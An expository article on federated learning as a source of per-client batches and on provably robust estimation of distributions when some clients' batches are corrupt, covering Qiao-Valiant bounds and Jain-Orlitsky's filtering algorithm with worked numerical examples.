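# Federated learning as a source of batch-structured data, and learning when some clients' batches are corrupt

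## How federated learning produces batches of data, one per client

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without first gathering the data into one database. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client computes something from its own data and sends the result to a server, which combines the results into an improved model and repeats the process. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016. In 2024, *Federated Learning in Practice*, by Daly, Eichner and colleagues, cited production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, with uses such as predicting the next word on a phone keyboard.

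Everything the server receives is grouped by client. Researchers in robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly bad data, call one client's whole contribution a batch. (This is unrelated to the minibatch of ordinary training, a handful of examples that a learning algorithm processes together.) The grouping matters because some clients may be faulty or dishonest, and corruption tends to affect a client's whole batch. For example, a hijacked phone can falsify everything it sends.

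Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, introduced the statistical problem with an example from phone keyboards. The goal is to use messages typed by millions of people to estimate the probability of each word that can follow a given phrase, such as "see you". No single person types the phrase often enough for a reliable estimate, so the data has to come from many phones, whose owners have different habits. A small share of these owners may also want to embarrass the keyboard's maker. Qiao and Valiant cite the "Google bombing" that by September 2006 had made George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure".

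### One round of federated averaging

The standard training procedure, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The server holds the current model, which is a long list of numbers wₜ. At the start of round t it picks a set S of clients from those available; for phones that usually means plugged in, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. It sends them wₜ and a training program. Client i, which holds mᵢ examples, then runs ordinary gradient descent at home: it cuts its examples into minibatches, works out for each minibatch which small change to the model would reduce the error, makes that change, and goes through its data one or more times. It ends with its own version of the model, wᵢ, and returns it. The server averages what comes back, weighting each client by the amount of data behind its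 answer:

wₜ₊₁ = Σ (mᵢ / M) · wᵢ, where both the sum and the total M = Σ mᵢ run over the clients in S.

The weights follow from the goal, which is a low average error over all examples, wherever they sit. A client with twice as many examples counts twice. The same rule reads more usefully in terms of the update Δᵢ = wᵢ − wₜ, the change that client i made to the model:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σ (mᵢ / M) · Δᵢ.

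An aggregation rule is any function a server uses to combine many updates into one. The weighted average is the simplest rule in common use.

Suppose each client takes only one step, using all its data at once. Then Δᵢ = −η gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the average error on client i's examples and η is the step size, and the weighted average is exactly the step that a central computer would have taken on the pooled data of that round's clients. McMahan and colleagues call this version FedSGD. Letting clients take many steps gives up this exact match but reduces the number of communication rounds. When they split the MNIST handwritten digits at random among 100 clients, a small network reached 99% accuracy after 626 rounds of FedSGD, but after only 20 rounds when each chosen client made five passes through its data in minibatches of ten. The reduction was smaller when they divided the images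 so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. FedSGD then took 483 rounds, and the version with many steps took 229.

They also ran a test similar to the keyboard example, on 10 million social-media posts grouped by author into more than 500,000 clients. With 200 clients in each round, federated averaging took 35 rounds to predict the next word correctly 10.5% of the time, and FedSGD took 820. The models are tiny by present standards, but Daly, Eichner and colleagues still counted federated averaging and its variants among the most popular algorithms in practice.

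### Counts and updates

A client's batch may be either m samples (or a histogram of them) or a single update vector computed from the samples.

Histograms come mostly from federated analytics, which computes statistics over data on users' devices and releases only the totals. For instance, a phone with Gboard keeps a running count of the emojis its owner sends, and Google's server later invites the phone to contribute to a tally. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find words missing from the keyboard's dictionary by building them up one character at a time. The server sends a group of phones the common beginnings found so far, such as "COV", and each phone returns a vector of votes for the extensions its owner has typed, such as "COVI", with random votes mixed in for privacy. The server adds the vectors,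 keeps the most popular extensions and repeats the process with a new group of phones. With up to 10,000 beginnings and 100 possible next characters, one vector can have a million entries. The production run involved 15 million users.

In the keyboard example, let the vocabulary have k words, and let phone i record m occasions on which its owner typed "see you" and then another word. Its histogram yᵢ lists the share of those occasions on which each word came next. If the owner picks "tomorrow" with probability 0.3, independently each time, the entry for "tomorrow" has mean 0.3 and standard deviation √(0.3 × 0.7 / m). For m = 20, the standard deviation is about 0.10, so one phone tells us little by itself. The average over 10,000 such phones has a standard deviation of about 0.001. But if 100 of the 10,000 are corrupt and report "tomorrow" every time, the expected average rises to 0.307, an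 error about seven times that standard deviation.

A one-step gradient, like a histogram, is the average of m vectors, one per sample. For a histogram, each vector has a 1 in the place of the observed word and 0 elsewhere. The histogram is also a special case of a model update. Let the model be a vector w of k guessed probabilities, and let the error on one sample be half the squared distance between w and that sample's 0–1 vector. The gradient on client i is then w − yᵢ, where yᵢ is the client's histogram, so one step of size 1 takes w to yᵢ. Federated averaging on this model returns the pooled word frequencies.

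A corrupt client can do more damage with an update than with a histogram. A histogram's entries cannot be negative and must add up to one, which limits how far a false histogram can be from a true one. An update can be any list of numbers, of any size, so a single enormous one can move a plain average arbitrarily far. An update also makes sense only relative to the model wₜ from which the client started, whereas a histogram means the same thing whenever it arrives.

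*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system for Gboard that departs from the usual account of federated learning, in which raw data never leaves the client. Phones no longer compute updates. They upload their training examples in encrypted form, and all training runs on Google's servers, inside secure hardware that decrypts the examples only for programs on a public list. The operator of the training run cannot read the examples. Each phone still contributes one batch of data, and the batches contain samples even though the purpose is to train a model.

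### Untrusted batches

The translation from federated learning into the statistical problem is short.

| Federated learning | Untrusted-batches problem | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Batch | N of them |
| Examples on the client | Samples in the batch | m, the batch size |
| Vocabulary or list of possible values | Alphabet | k, the alphabet size |
| Compromised or faulty client | Corrupted batch | fraction α, number b = αN |
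| Differences between users | Client shift | ω |

Honest clients, which follow the protocol on their real data, make up the remaining fraction γ = 1 − α. Notation varies between papers. Qiao and Valiant use k for the batch size and n for the alphabet size. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) uses n for the number of clients and η for the corrupted fraction.

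The aim is to estimate a target distribution p closely, as measured by L1 or total variation distance. The L1 distance between p and an estimate q is the sum of the absolute differences, Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ|, over all k values. Total variation distance is half of that, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same set of values. If "soon", "tomorrow" and "there" follow "see you" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an estimate gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the L1 distance is 0.2 and the total variation distance is 0.1. Qiao and Valiant use the two names interchangeably, which doesn't affect rates of growth but can make a constant wrong by a factor of two.

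Client shift is also measured in total variation distance. Each honest phone has its own distribution pᵢ, since its owner may say "see you later" more than most people do, and ω is the largest distance between any honest pᵢ and p. When ω = 0, all honest clients draw from p.

Corrupting a fraction of clients does much more confined damage than corrupting the same fraction of samples. Suppose 1,000 phones hold 100 samples each, and let α be 1%. If the adversary controls 1% of the clients, 10 phones may send anything, but the other 990 batches are intact. If the adversary controls 1% of the samples, it can corrupt one of them on every phone and leave no clean batch. Batch methods can reach a smaller error because they use this difference, which is lost when an analyst pools all the samples without tracking which client sent them.

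This literature assumes a very strong adversary. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, allow the adversary to choose the contents of the corrupted batches after looking at all the honest ones. In Kamath and colleagues' formal statement, all N clients first draw honest batches and the adversary then overwrites up to αN of them, so it can also remove honest data of its choice. Hardly anyone expects a real attacker to see the data on every phone, but a guarantee against such an adversary also covers everything milder, from a software fault that scrambles some phones' data to a group of users who coordinate their lies. The equivalent in work on federated training is the Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything, through a fault or through malice.

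### Where the translation is loose

Federated training takes many rounds, whereas in the untrusted-batches problem the analyst receives N batches once and produces an estimate. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives 500 to 10,000 rounds as the typical range for phones. In every round, the honest clients start from a model that earlier corrupt updates may have shifted. A theorem about one set of batches therefore covers only one round, and a further argument has to show that the errors do not build up across rounds.

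Each round also involves only some of the clients, between 50 and 5,000 phones according to the same source, so the corrupted fraction in a round varies around the fraction in the population. If 1% of all phones are corrupt and the server picks 50 at random, three or more of the 50 (at least 6%) will be corrupt in about 1.4% of rounds, or about 14 rounds in 1,000. Deviations this large are rarer when each round includes more phones.

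The choice of phones is not really random either. In the older Gboard system, a Japanese language model trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each. Daly, Xiao and colleagues found that only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available during that time contributed, filling about 19.5 million places, or more than two each on average. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, were more likely to be selected. An attacker who kept many phones constantly plugged in and idle would presumably be over-represented too. The newer system collects uploads before training starts and can use each of them equally often, which removes the unevenness among the phones that upload.

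When a client takes several local steps, its update is less like an average of m samples. Each gradient after the first depends on the model produced by the previous step, and the client's model drifts towards one that fits its own data. McMahan and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a model on Shakespeare's plays with one client per speaking role. Training could stall or diverge when clients made very many local passes per round. The rule that chance error shrinks like 1/√m is therefore an approximation at best for such updates.

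Real batches also differ in size. Among the Shakespeare clients, some roles had very many lines and many had only a few. Federated averaging gives a client with 5,000 examples as much weight as a hundred clients with 50 each, so α can badly understate the corrupt share of the average if it counts clients. The server ordinarily cannot check a client's batch size mᵢ either, because it never receives the examples. Qiao and Valiant require only that every honest batch contain at least m samples, and an analyst can meet that condition by cutting down the larger batches and discarding the extra examples. Deployed systems often cap batch sizes for privacy or convenience. Sun and colleagues allowed each user 60 words over 60 days.

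The least realistic assumption seems to be that a client's samples are independent. People repeat themselves, and twenty uses of "see you" may all come from one week of arranging the same dinner. If every pair of a client's m samples has correlation ρ, the batch is equivalent to only m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent samples, which is about nine when m = 100 and ρ = 0.1. A guarantee that improves with m is then too optimistic unless it uses this smaller number for m. The system can add to the problem by deliberately not sampling at random. In the production run that Sun and colleagues describe, a phone with too many candidate words reported the ones its owner typed most.

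The server may not be able to inspect the batches it holds. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server sees only the sum of the clients' contributions. Google Research's *Federated Analytics* describes a song-recognition feature whose engineers see recognition rates only after the system has added up the rates from hundreds of phones.

### Phones and institutions

How much this matters depends on the type of client. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device learning, over as many as 10¹⁰ phones or other devices, from cross-silo learning, over some 2 to 100 organisations. Hospitals have used cross-silo learning to train models on medical records, and banks have used it to train fraud detectors. The server can identify each organisation, which can take part in every round and keep information from one round to the next. The server usually can't identify individual phones,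 and 5% or more of those in a round are likely to drop out before it ends. Each phone may also hold less data, as *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes, and the server has little control over which phones it can reach.

The corrupted fraction α means something different for phones than for hospitals. One per cent of ten million phones is 100,000 devices, which an attacker would have to buy, infect or simulate. Among ten hospitals, the smallest α above zero is 10%, and one hospital with careless data handling is enough to reach it. Institutions have large batches, which should favour methods that exploit batch size, but the theorems also require many batches. The guarantee for Kamath and colleagues' robust estimator requires on the order of k / (α² log(1/α)) clients, however many samples each client holds. For a vocabulary of k = 10,000 words and α = 5%, that is more than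 a million clients before constant factors, which a popular phone keyboard has. For a yes-or-no quantity (k = 2) and α = 10%, it is still close to ninety, more hospitals than most medical collaborations could recruit.

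## Why knowing which client sent the data limits the damage

In the untrusted-batches problem, the server receives samples grouped into batches, but it has no labels showing which batches are honest. The grouping is the only information it has that an analyst with the same samples in one pile would lack. Qiao and Valiant showed that using this grouping reduces the adversary's unavoidable effect by a factor of about √m, where m is the number of samples in each batch.

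### The limit for pooled data

Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, give an example of how an adversary can fool an analyst who sees only the pile of samples. Suppose that only two words, "soon" and "later", can follow "see you", and that the truth is one of two distributions. Under (1, 0), people always type "soon". Under (1 − α, α), they type "later" a fraction α of the time. The adversary controls a fraction α of the samples. If the truth is (1, 0), it changes all its samples to "later", so the pile contains the two words in the proportions 1 − α and α. If the truth is (1 − α, α), it draws its samples honestly, and the proportions are the same. The analyst sees the same data in both cases, and collecting more of it doesn't help.

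The L1 distance between the two distributions is 2α. By the triangle inequality, any estimate is at least α away from one of them, so its error is at least α if that distribution is the true one.

Raw word frequencies already come close to this limit. If a fraction α of the pooled samples is false, those samples shift the frequencies by at most 2α in L1 distance, so with plenty of data a better estimator can gain at most a factor of two. When each client has only one sample, the grouping carries no information, and Kamath and colleagues note that the raw frequencies are optimal up to a constant factor.

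The example no longer works with larger batches. If α = 0.1 and each phone has 100 samples, an honest phone under (0.9, 0.1) has a chance of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, of containing no "later". Under (1, 0), no honest phone contains the word. The server can therefore tell the two distributions apart by checking whether most phones contain "later", and an adversary with a tenth of the phones can't change the result.

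### The error with batches

For α below 1/900 and enough clients, Qiao and Valiant proved that an estimator can achieve L1 error of order

ω + α/√m

with high probability. For pooled data the corresponding limit is of order ω + α, as Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, point out. With 100 samples per client, the adversary's part of the error is therefore about ten times smaller, constants aside.

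No estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Qiao and Valiant proved that, for every batch size and every α below 1/2, no algorithm can achieve an error below order ω + α/√m with probability above one half, even when the data can take only two values. When ω = 0, the bound in L1 distance is α/√(2m). It holds even with infinitely many clients. Adding clients reduces the error due to chance, but the number of corrupt clients grows in proportion, so only larger batches reduce the error due to the adversary.

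Adding clients or enlarging batches does not reduce the ω term. If honest phones can differ from the target by 0.05 and 1% of phones are corrupt, the guarantee is of order 0.05 with or without grouping the data by client. The theorem is useful mainly when honest clients are similar enough that ω is well below α, which is a strong assumption for phone users.

The theorem also requires on the order of (k + m + log(1/δ))/α² clients, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With fewer clients, chance error can matter more than corruption. Jain and Orlitsky give the worst-case L1 error after s honest samples as √(2(k − 1)/(πs)). For 10 million phones with 20 samples each and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, this chance error is about 0.006. If 0.1% of the phones are corrupt, they can shift the pooled frequencies by at most 0.002, so a server that ignores the grouping loses little. If 5% are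 corrupt, the shift can reach 0.1, whereas the limit for methods that use the batches is of order 0.01.

### A fair coin with one corrupt client in ten

Suppose there are a very large number of clients. Nine tenths are honest, and each tosses a fair coin m times. The other tenth report heads every time. The pooled frequency of heads is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 for any batch size m.

A server that knows the grouping can calculate each client's frequency of heads and take the median. The corrupt clients all have the highest frequencies, so the lower half of the list contains only honest clients, who make up 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%, of all honest clients. The median is therefore the 55.6th percentile of the honest frequencies. These form a bell curve around 0.5 with standard deviation 0.5/√m, so the corrupt clients raise the median by 0.14 standard deviations, or about 0.07/√m.

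| Tosses per client, m | Standard deviation of an honest client's frequency | Pooled frequency | Median frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.5007 |

For m = 100 the formula gives 0.507, but a client with 100 tosses can only report a frequency in whole hundredths. About 54% of honest clients get 50 heads or fewer and 62% get 51 or fewer, so the median is 0.51. With a single toss per client, each client's frequency is 0 or 1 and 55% of clients report 1, so the median is 1, which is a misleading estimate.

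A server can easily spot and drop a client that reports 100 heads out of 100. If the corrupt clients instead report 60 heads, two standard deviations above the expected number, their reports don't stand out individually, because about 3% of honest clients get 60 or more by luck. But these reports do much less harm, raising the average only to 0.51. For m = 10,000, two standard deviations is a frequency difference of just 0.01, and the average rises to 0.501. Jain and Orlitsky build their estimator on the observation that corrupt batches within a few standard deviations of the honest ones can shift the average by only a few times α/√m, and that if many of them go further, the server can detect the excess spread.

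### Where the square root comes from

The general argument is that two distributions are easier to tell apart when each client supplies m samples instead of one. For example, if one coin lands heads with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51, the total variation distance between their distributions is 0.01 for a single toss, about 0.08 for a batch of 100 tosses and 0.68 for a batch of 10,000. If someone picks one of the coins at random and shows you a batch of its tosses, your best chance of naming the right coin is ½(1 + D), where D is the distance between the batch distributions. That is 50.5% after one toss, 54% after 100 and 84% after 10,000.

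Qiao and Valiant prove that this growth is general. If two distributions are a total variation distance d < 1/(15√m) apart, their m-fold products (the distributions of m independent samples from each) are at least d√m/15 apart. The result limits d because total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the growth has to level off.

The limit on the error is easiest to derive when ω = 0 and the number of clients is unlimited. The observed mixture of batches lies within α of the honest batch distribution, because only a fraction α of the batches is false. If two targets p and q could both have produced the observed mixture, their batch distributions lie within 2α of each other. By the inequality above, p and q are at most about 30α/√m apart, provided that α is small, so any target that fits the data is close to the true one. The pooled version of the argument lacks the factor of √m, so two targets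 up to 2α apart can both fit.

For some pairs the distance grows faster than √m. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proved a lower bound that becomes d√m, up to a constant, when all m samples come from the same distribution. The obvious upper bound is dm. He also showed that no estimate based only on the single-sample distances can close the gap between them. For coins, Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that is correct up to a constant. The distance between m tosses of a coin with probability p of heads and m tosses of one with probability q is of the order of the smallest of three numbers:

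1, m|p − q| and √m|p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q)).

Near a fair coin the last denominator is about 1, and the distance grows as √m. When both probabilities are close to zero, the middle number can be the smallest, and the distance grows linearly in m until it approaches 1. For example, suppose nobody types one word and people type a second word once in 10,000 times. A batch of 100 samples contains the second word with probability about 1%, a hundred times the probability for one sample. This is why batches defeat the adversary so easily in the example with (1, 0). The theorem has √m because the fair coin is the hard case.

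Avital and colleagues also show that replacing the m samples by their histogram leaves the distance unchanged. The distance is therefore the same whether a server receives each phone's words in the order the owner typed them or only the word counts.

### Two coins that no estimator can tell apart

Qiao and Valiant prove the lower bound with two nearly fair coins, whose probabilities of heads are ½(1 − α/√(2m)) and ½(1 + α/√(2m)). For α = 0.1 and m = 100, these are 0.4965 and 0.5035. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance in terms of relative entropy, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Relative entropy adds up over independent tosses, so the inequality shows that the total variation distance between batches of m tosses from the two coins is at most α.

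The adversary can then make the two cases look identical. For each possible sequence of m tosses, take the larger of its two probabilities, one under each coin. These maxima add up to 1 + D, where D is the distance between the batch distributions, so dividing each by 1 + D gives a probability distribution, which the adversary uses as a target in both cases. Honest clients supply a fraction 1 − α of the batches, drawn from the real coin. Because D is at most α, their contribution to the probability of each sequence is no more than the target, and the corrupt clients can supply the rest. The server therefore receives batches with the same distribution whichever coin is real. In one of the two cases, its estimate must be wrong by at least half the distance between the coins, which gives the L1 bound of α/√(2m).

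Client shift increases the ambiguity. Suppose the honest clients toss the same two coins as before, but each coin is now off from its target by ω, with the two targets further apart than the coins. All the honest clients then err in the same direction, and this error can't be detected from the data.

The construction also shows that this kind of adversary needs exactly D/(1 + D) of the clients to be corrupt to make any two distributions indistinguishable. For coins with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51, that share is 1% when each client tosses once, 7% when each tosses 100 times and 41% when each tosses 10,000 times. An adversary that can also overwrite honest batches of its choice needs a somewhat smaller share, D/2, but the √m factor stays the same.

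The formula implies that the median does about as well as any estimator can in the coin example. With 10% of clients corrupt and 100 tosses per client, an adversary can make coins with heads probabilities of about 0.493 and 0.507 indistinguishable. Any estimator must therefore be off by about 0.007 for at least one of them, and the median moves by about the same amount before rounding.

### Estimating the probability of every subset

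Taking medians word by word is not enough for a large vocabulary, because the errors add up across words. Suppose 100 words are equally likely, each client has 10,000 samples and α = 0.1. The corrupt clients spread their samples over only 50 of the words. Each word's frequency has a standard deviation of about 0.001 across honest clients, so its median moves by about 0.00014, upwards for those 50 words and downwards for the rest. The total L1 error is about 0.014, ten times the coin's. For k equally likely words, the error is √k times the coin's.

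Treating the 50 favoured words as a group exposes the attack, because honest clients have about half their samples in the group while corrupt clients have all of theirs there. As in the coin example, the group's median frequency moves only to 0.5007. An estimate that is accurate for every set of words is also accurate in total variation distance.

Discarding phones whose histograms look unusual would not work either. Jain and Orlitsky observe that a histogram of m samples from a uniform distribution over k values is at L1 distance at least 2(1 − m/k) from that distribution. With 20 samples from 10,000 equally likely words, even an honest phone's histogram is at distance at least 1.996, close to the maximum of 2.

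The first algorithm of Qiao and Valiant therefore estimates the probability of each subset S of the vocabulary separately:

1. For each client, count how many of its m samples fall in S, and record what share of clients have a count of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m.
2. Honest counts follow binomial distributions (the distribution of the number of heads in m tosses) whose success probabilities are all within ω of p(S). Divide the range from 0 to 1 into overlapping windows, each a few times ω wide.
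3. For each window, use a linear program to check whether some mixture of binomials with success probabilities in the window lies within 2α of the recorded shares. Return the middle of the first window that passes.

The window around the true p(S) passes with high probability, because the corrupt clients can change the recorded shares by at most α and the rest of the allowance covers chance error and rounding. A window far from p(S) fails because of the √m growth in distance. Once the algorithm has an estimate for every subset, another linear program finds a distribution q that matches every estimate to within the proven error. A solution exists because the true p is one. Any solution is close to p on every subset.

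A set of k words has 2ᵏ subsets, or about a billion when k is 30, and the running time is polynomial in 2ᵏ. The number of clients needed grows only linearly in k, because the chance of a bad estimate for any one subset falls exponentially as clients are added.

The proven constants are large too. With ω = 0, the proof bounds the total variation error by 120α/√m, whereas plain pooled frequencies are wrong by at most α plus chance error, so the guarantee is better than pooling only when each client has more than 14,400 samples. The true constant is probably far smaller, since the median of the coin frequencies is wrong by only about 0.7α/√m when α = 0.1. The large constants also restrict α. The proof's error bound for a single subset is 60α/√m, which must be below 1/(15√m) to stay in the range where the √m growth applies, so α must be below 1/900, or about 0.11%. Qiao and Valiant say that more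 careful constants would relax this slightly. No method can work once α reaches one half, because the corrupt clients could then imitate an honest population with a different distribution.

### Approximating the table of batches

The second algorithm of Qiao and Valiant applies only when ω = 0. It builds a table A that records, for every possible ordered batch of m words, the share of clients that sent that batch. With no corruption and unlimited clients, the entry for "soon, soon, later" would be p(soon) × p(soon) × p(later). A table of such products is called a rank-1 tensor. The algorithm looks for a distribution q whose table of products is close to A in L1 distance. Finding the best rank-1 approximation is NP-hard in general for tables with three or more dimensions, so an efficient method for all cases is thought not to exist. But the algorithm uses the fact that all but a fraction α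 of this table comes from a true rank-1 tensor.

The algorithm makes a list of candidate distributions. One candidate is the frequency of each word in first position across all batches. For every possible first word, the algorithm then keeps only the batches that begin with that word, removes the word from them, and repeats the procedure on the remaining m − 1 positions to get more candidates.

At least one candidate must be close to p. If the corrupt batches use first words in roughly the right proportions, the frequencies over all batches are accurate. Otherwise the corrupt batches use some fairly common word too rarely, so they make up a smaller share of the batches that begin with it. Repeating the argument leads to a candidate within total variation distance 6α/m of p, apart from chance error. For large m, the lower bound rules out any estimator that guarantees this accuracy, and the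 server can't guarantee it because it doesn't know which candidate is this close. The algorithm chooses the candidate whose table of products best matches A, and the guarantee for that choice is only of order α/√m.

The running time is polynomial in (km)ᵐ, and the required number of clients grows similarly. Chen and colleagues object that few applications have enough data to see nearly every possible batch. With 10,000 words and 20 samples per phone, the table has 10⁸⁰ entries. With three samples per phone, it has 10¹² entries, but √m is then only about 1.7. The tensor algorithm is fast only for small batches, where grouping helps least, and the subset algorithm is fast only for small vocabularies.

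Qiao and Valiant left open whether an efficient algorithm could match their error. Two years later, Jain and Orlitsky gave a polynomial-time estimator that works for α up to 0.4, with error larger by only a factor of √log(1/α). They then showed that batches give a similar benefit when training classifiers.

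## Efficient algorithms for estimating a distribution when some batches are corrupt

Jain and Orlitsky's estimator is a filter, which means it deletes suspicious batches and averages the histograms of the rest. Qiao and Valiant's subset algorithm examines all 2ᵏ subsets of the vocabulary, and the hard part is finding the suspicious batches without doing that.

### Why one batch is not enough

Suppose that 10,000 words are equally likely and that a corrupt phone draws its 20 samples from only 5,000 of them. The L1 distance between the two distributions is 1, half of the maximum. But a typical batch from either phone is a list of 20 different words. A word repeats in about 2% of batches from an honest phone and about 4% of batches from the corrupt one. Even with the exact true distribution, a server could not tell whether a typical batch is corrupt unless it also had the list of the attacker's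 5,000 words. The server therefore has to compare batches and look for a set of words that, taken as a whole, appears too often in many of them.

The problem is much easier when m is large compared with k, because each histogram is then accurate by itself. Jain and Orlitsky give the example of three clients, one of them corrupt. The server can average the two histograms closest to each other, with an expected error of order √(k/m). This is about 0.01 for 100 words and a million samples per client, but with 10,000 words and 20 samples per client the estimate is useless.

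### Comparing two estimates of the variance

If all honest clients share the distribution p, then for any subset S, the frequencies of S in their batches have mean p(S) and variance p(S)(1 − p(S))/m. Because the mean determines the variance, the server can estimate the variance either by computing the observed variance of the clients' frequencies or by using the average frequency of S across clients, p̄(S), to calculate p̄(S)(1 − p̄(S))/m.

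If all clients are honest, the observed and predicted variances differ only by chance. A corrupt batch at distance r from the honest frequencies increases the observed variance in proportion to r², but it shifts the mean, and therefore the predicted variance, only in proportion to r.

In the coin example with m = 100, when a tenth of the clients always report heads, the predicted variance is 0.0025 and the observed variance is 0.0248, about ten times as large. If those clients report 60 heads instead, the predicted variance is unchanged and the observed variance is only 0.0032, but these clients also do much less harm.

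The search subtracts the predicted variance from each subset's observed variance because variance naturally depends on the subset's probability. A subset with probability 0.5 has about 25 times the variance of a subset with probability 0.01, so searching for the largest observed variance would often return a subset on which every client is honest.

### The filter step by step

The filter repeats four steps:

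1. Average the histograms of the remaining clients.
2. Find a subset S with a large gap between observed and predicted variance.
3. If the gap is below a threshold, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, score each remaining batch by how far its frequency of S lies from the median, delete batches at random in proportion to their scores, and go back to step 1.

For step 2, the server computes the k × k covariance matrix of the clients' histograms and subtracts the covariance matrix expected under the average distribution to get a matrix D. The gap for a subset S is the sum of all entries of D whose row and column are both in S. Finding the subset with the largest gap is a combinatorial problem with no known efficient solution in general, so Jain and Orlitsky solve it approximately.

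Their method first gives each word a sign, +1 if it is in S and −1 if it isn't. Every histogram adds up to one, so each row of D adds up to zero. This makes the sum, over all i and j, of Dᵢⱼ times the signs of words i and j equal to four times the gap. The method then replaces each sign with a unit vector in many dimensions, and each product of signs with the inner product of the two vectors. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that can be solved in polynomial time. A randomised procedure due to Alon and Naor then rounds the vectors back to signs. The gap of the resulting subset is at least 0.56 times the largest gap of any subset. If the gap found is small, every other subset's gap is therefore also small, at most about 1.8 times as large.

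In step 4, a batch scores zero if its frequency of S is within 3√(ln(6e/α)/m) of the median. Otherwise, its score is the squared distance from the median. The filter deletes one batch at random, with probability proportional to its score, and repeats this until the total score falls below 20 times the proven bound on the honest batches' total score. Until then, honest batches account for at most a twentieth of the total, so each deleted batch is corrupt with probability at least 95%. Always deleting the highest-scoring batch would not give this guarantee, because an honest batch might score highest by chance.

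The filter deletes few honest batches over the whole run. For example, with 10,000 clients, 1,000 of them corrupt, it deletes fewer than 100 honest batches with high probability. It stops after fewer than m rounds.

Some corrupt batches may survive the filter. If a fraction α of the batches lies at distance r from the honest frequencies, these batches shift the mean by about αr and add about αr² to the variance. The filter has to tolerate a variance gap of order α·log(1/α)/m, because the most extreme fraction α of honest clients lies about √log(1/α) standard deviations from the centre, and an adversary can remove or imitate them. Corrupt batches can therefore stay undetected at distances r of order √(log(1/α)/m). They then shift the mean by order α√(log(1/α)/m), which is larger than the unavoidable error of order α/√m by a factor of √log(1/α).

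### The guarantee and its constant

Jain and Orlitsky prove that the L1 error is at most

100·α·√(log(1/α)/m)

with a probability of failure that shrinks exponentially in k. The theorem assumes α ≤ 0.4 and ω = 0, and it requires on the order of k/(α² log(1/α)) batches. For k = 200 and α = 0.1 that is about 8,700 batches before the constant factor. With fewer batches, chance error of order √(k/(mN)) takes over, the same order as for honest data of the same size. When honest clients differ, a version with adjusted parameters adds a term of order ω.

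The limit of 0.4 comes from using the median. The proof allows one sixth of the honest clients to have frequencies far from p(S). If 40% of clients are corrupt, these honest clients make up another 10%, so the two groups together are half of all clients. A larger corrupt share could move the median too far for the proof to work. Jain and Orlitsky say the algorithm itself works for any α below one half.

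No estimator can guarantee an L1 error below α from pooled data. Because of its constant of 100, the theorem's bound falls below α only when m exceeds 10,000·ln(1/α), or about 23,000 samples per client at α = 0.1. The detailed proof's bound has ln(6e/α) in place of ln(1/α), which raises the figure to about 51,000. The table compares the simpler form of the bound with the lower limit α/√(2m) that holds for every estimator.

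| Samples per client, m | Proven error bound at α = 0.1 | Limit for pooled data | Limit for any estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.52 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.0007 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |

The filter's thresholds are just as loose. With the constants from the proof and α = 0.1, the filter allows a variance gap of about 38/m. Clients that always report heads produce a gap of about 0.0225, so the filter would delete none of them unless each client had more than about 1,700 tosses. A practical version needs tighter thresholds.

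Jain and Orlitsky chose the parameters for their simulations with small trial runs. They compared the filter with the pooled frequencies and with an oracle, an estimator that is told which batches are corrupt and averages the others. In one experiment, 80,000 honest clients each held 1,000 samples from a vocabulary of 200 words, and the corrupted fraction α went up to 0.49. At lower values of α, the filter was essentially as accurate as the oracle, and its error grew roughly in proportion to α. In another experiment, with α = 0.4 and vocabularies of different sizes, the filter's error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of the pooled frequencies. Each run took a fraction of a second on a laptop.

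These results suggest that the true constant is far below 100, at least for the attacks in the simulations. The corrupt batches came from a false distribution. The filter easily found them when this distribution was far from the true one, and they did little harm when it was close, so Jain and Orlitsky tried many distances and reported the worst result. They don't describe an attacker that looks at the honest batches before choosing its own. Such an attacker could certainly do more harm than the oracle comparison suggests. At α = 0.49 and m = 1,000, the lower limit on any estimator's error is 0.011, while the oracle's chance error with this much data is about 0.001.

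### Higher moments and structured distributions

Chen and colleagues independently reached nearly the same error in 2019 by a different method. They look for a large set of batches whose frequencies on every subset of words have a small t-th moment (the average t-th power of the distance from the mean). For honest batches, this moment is at most of order (t/m)^(t/2).

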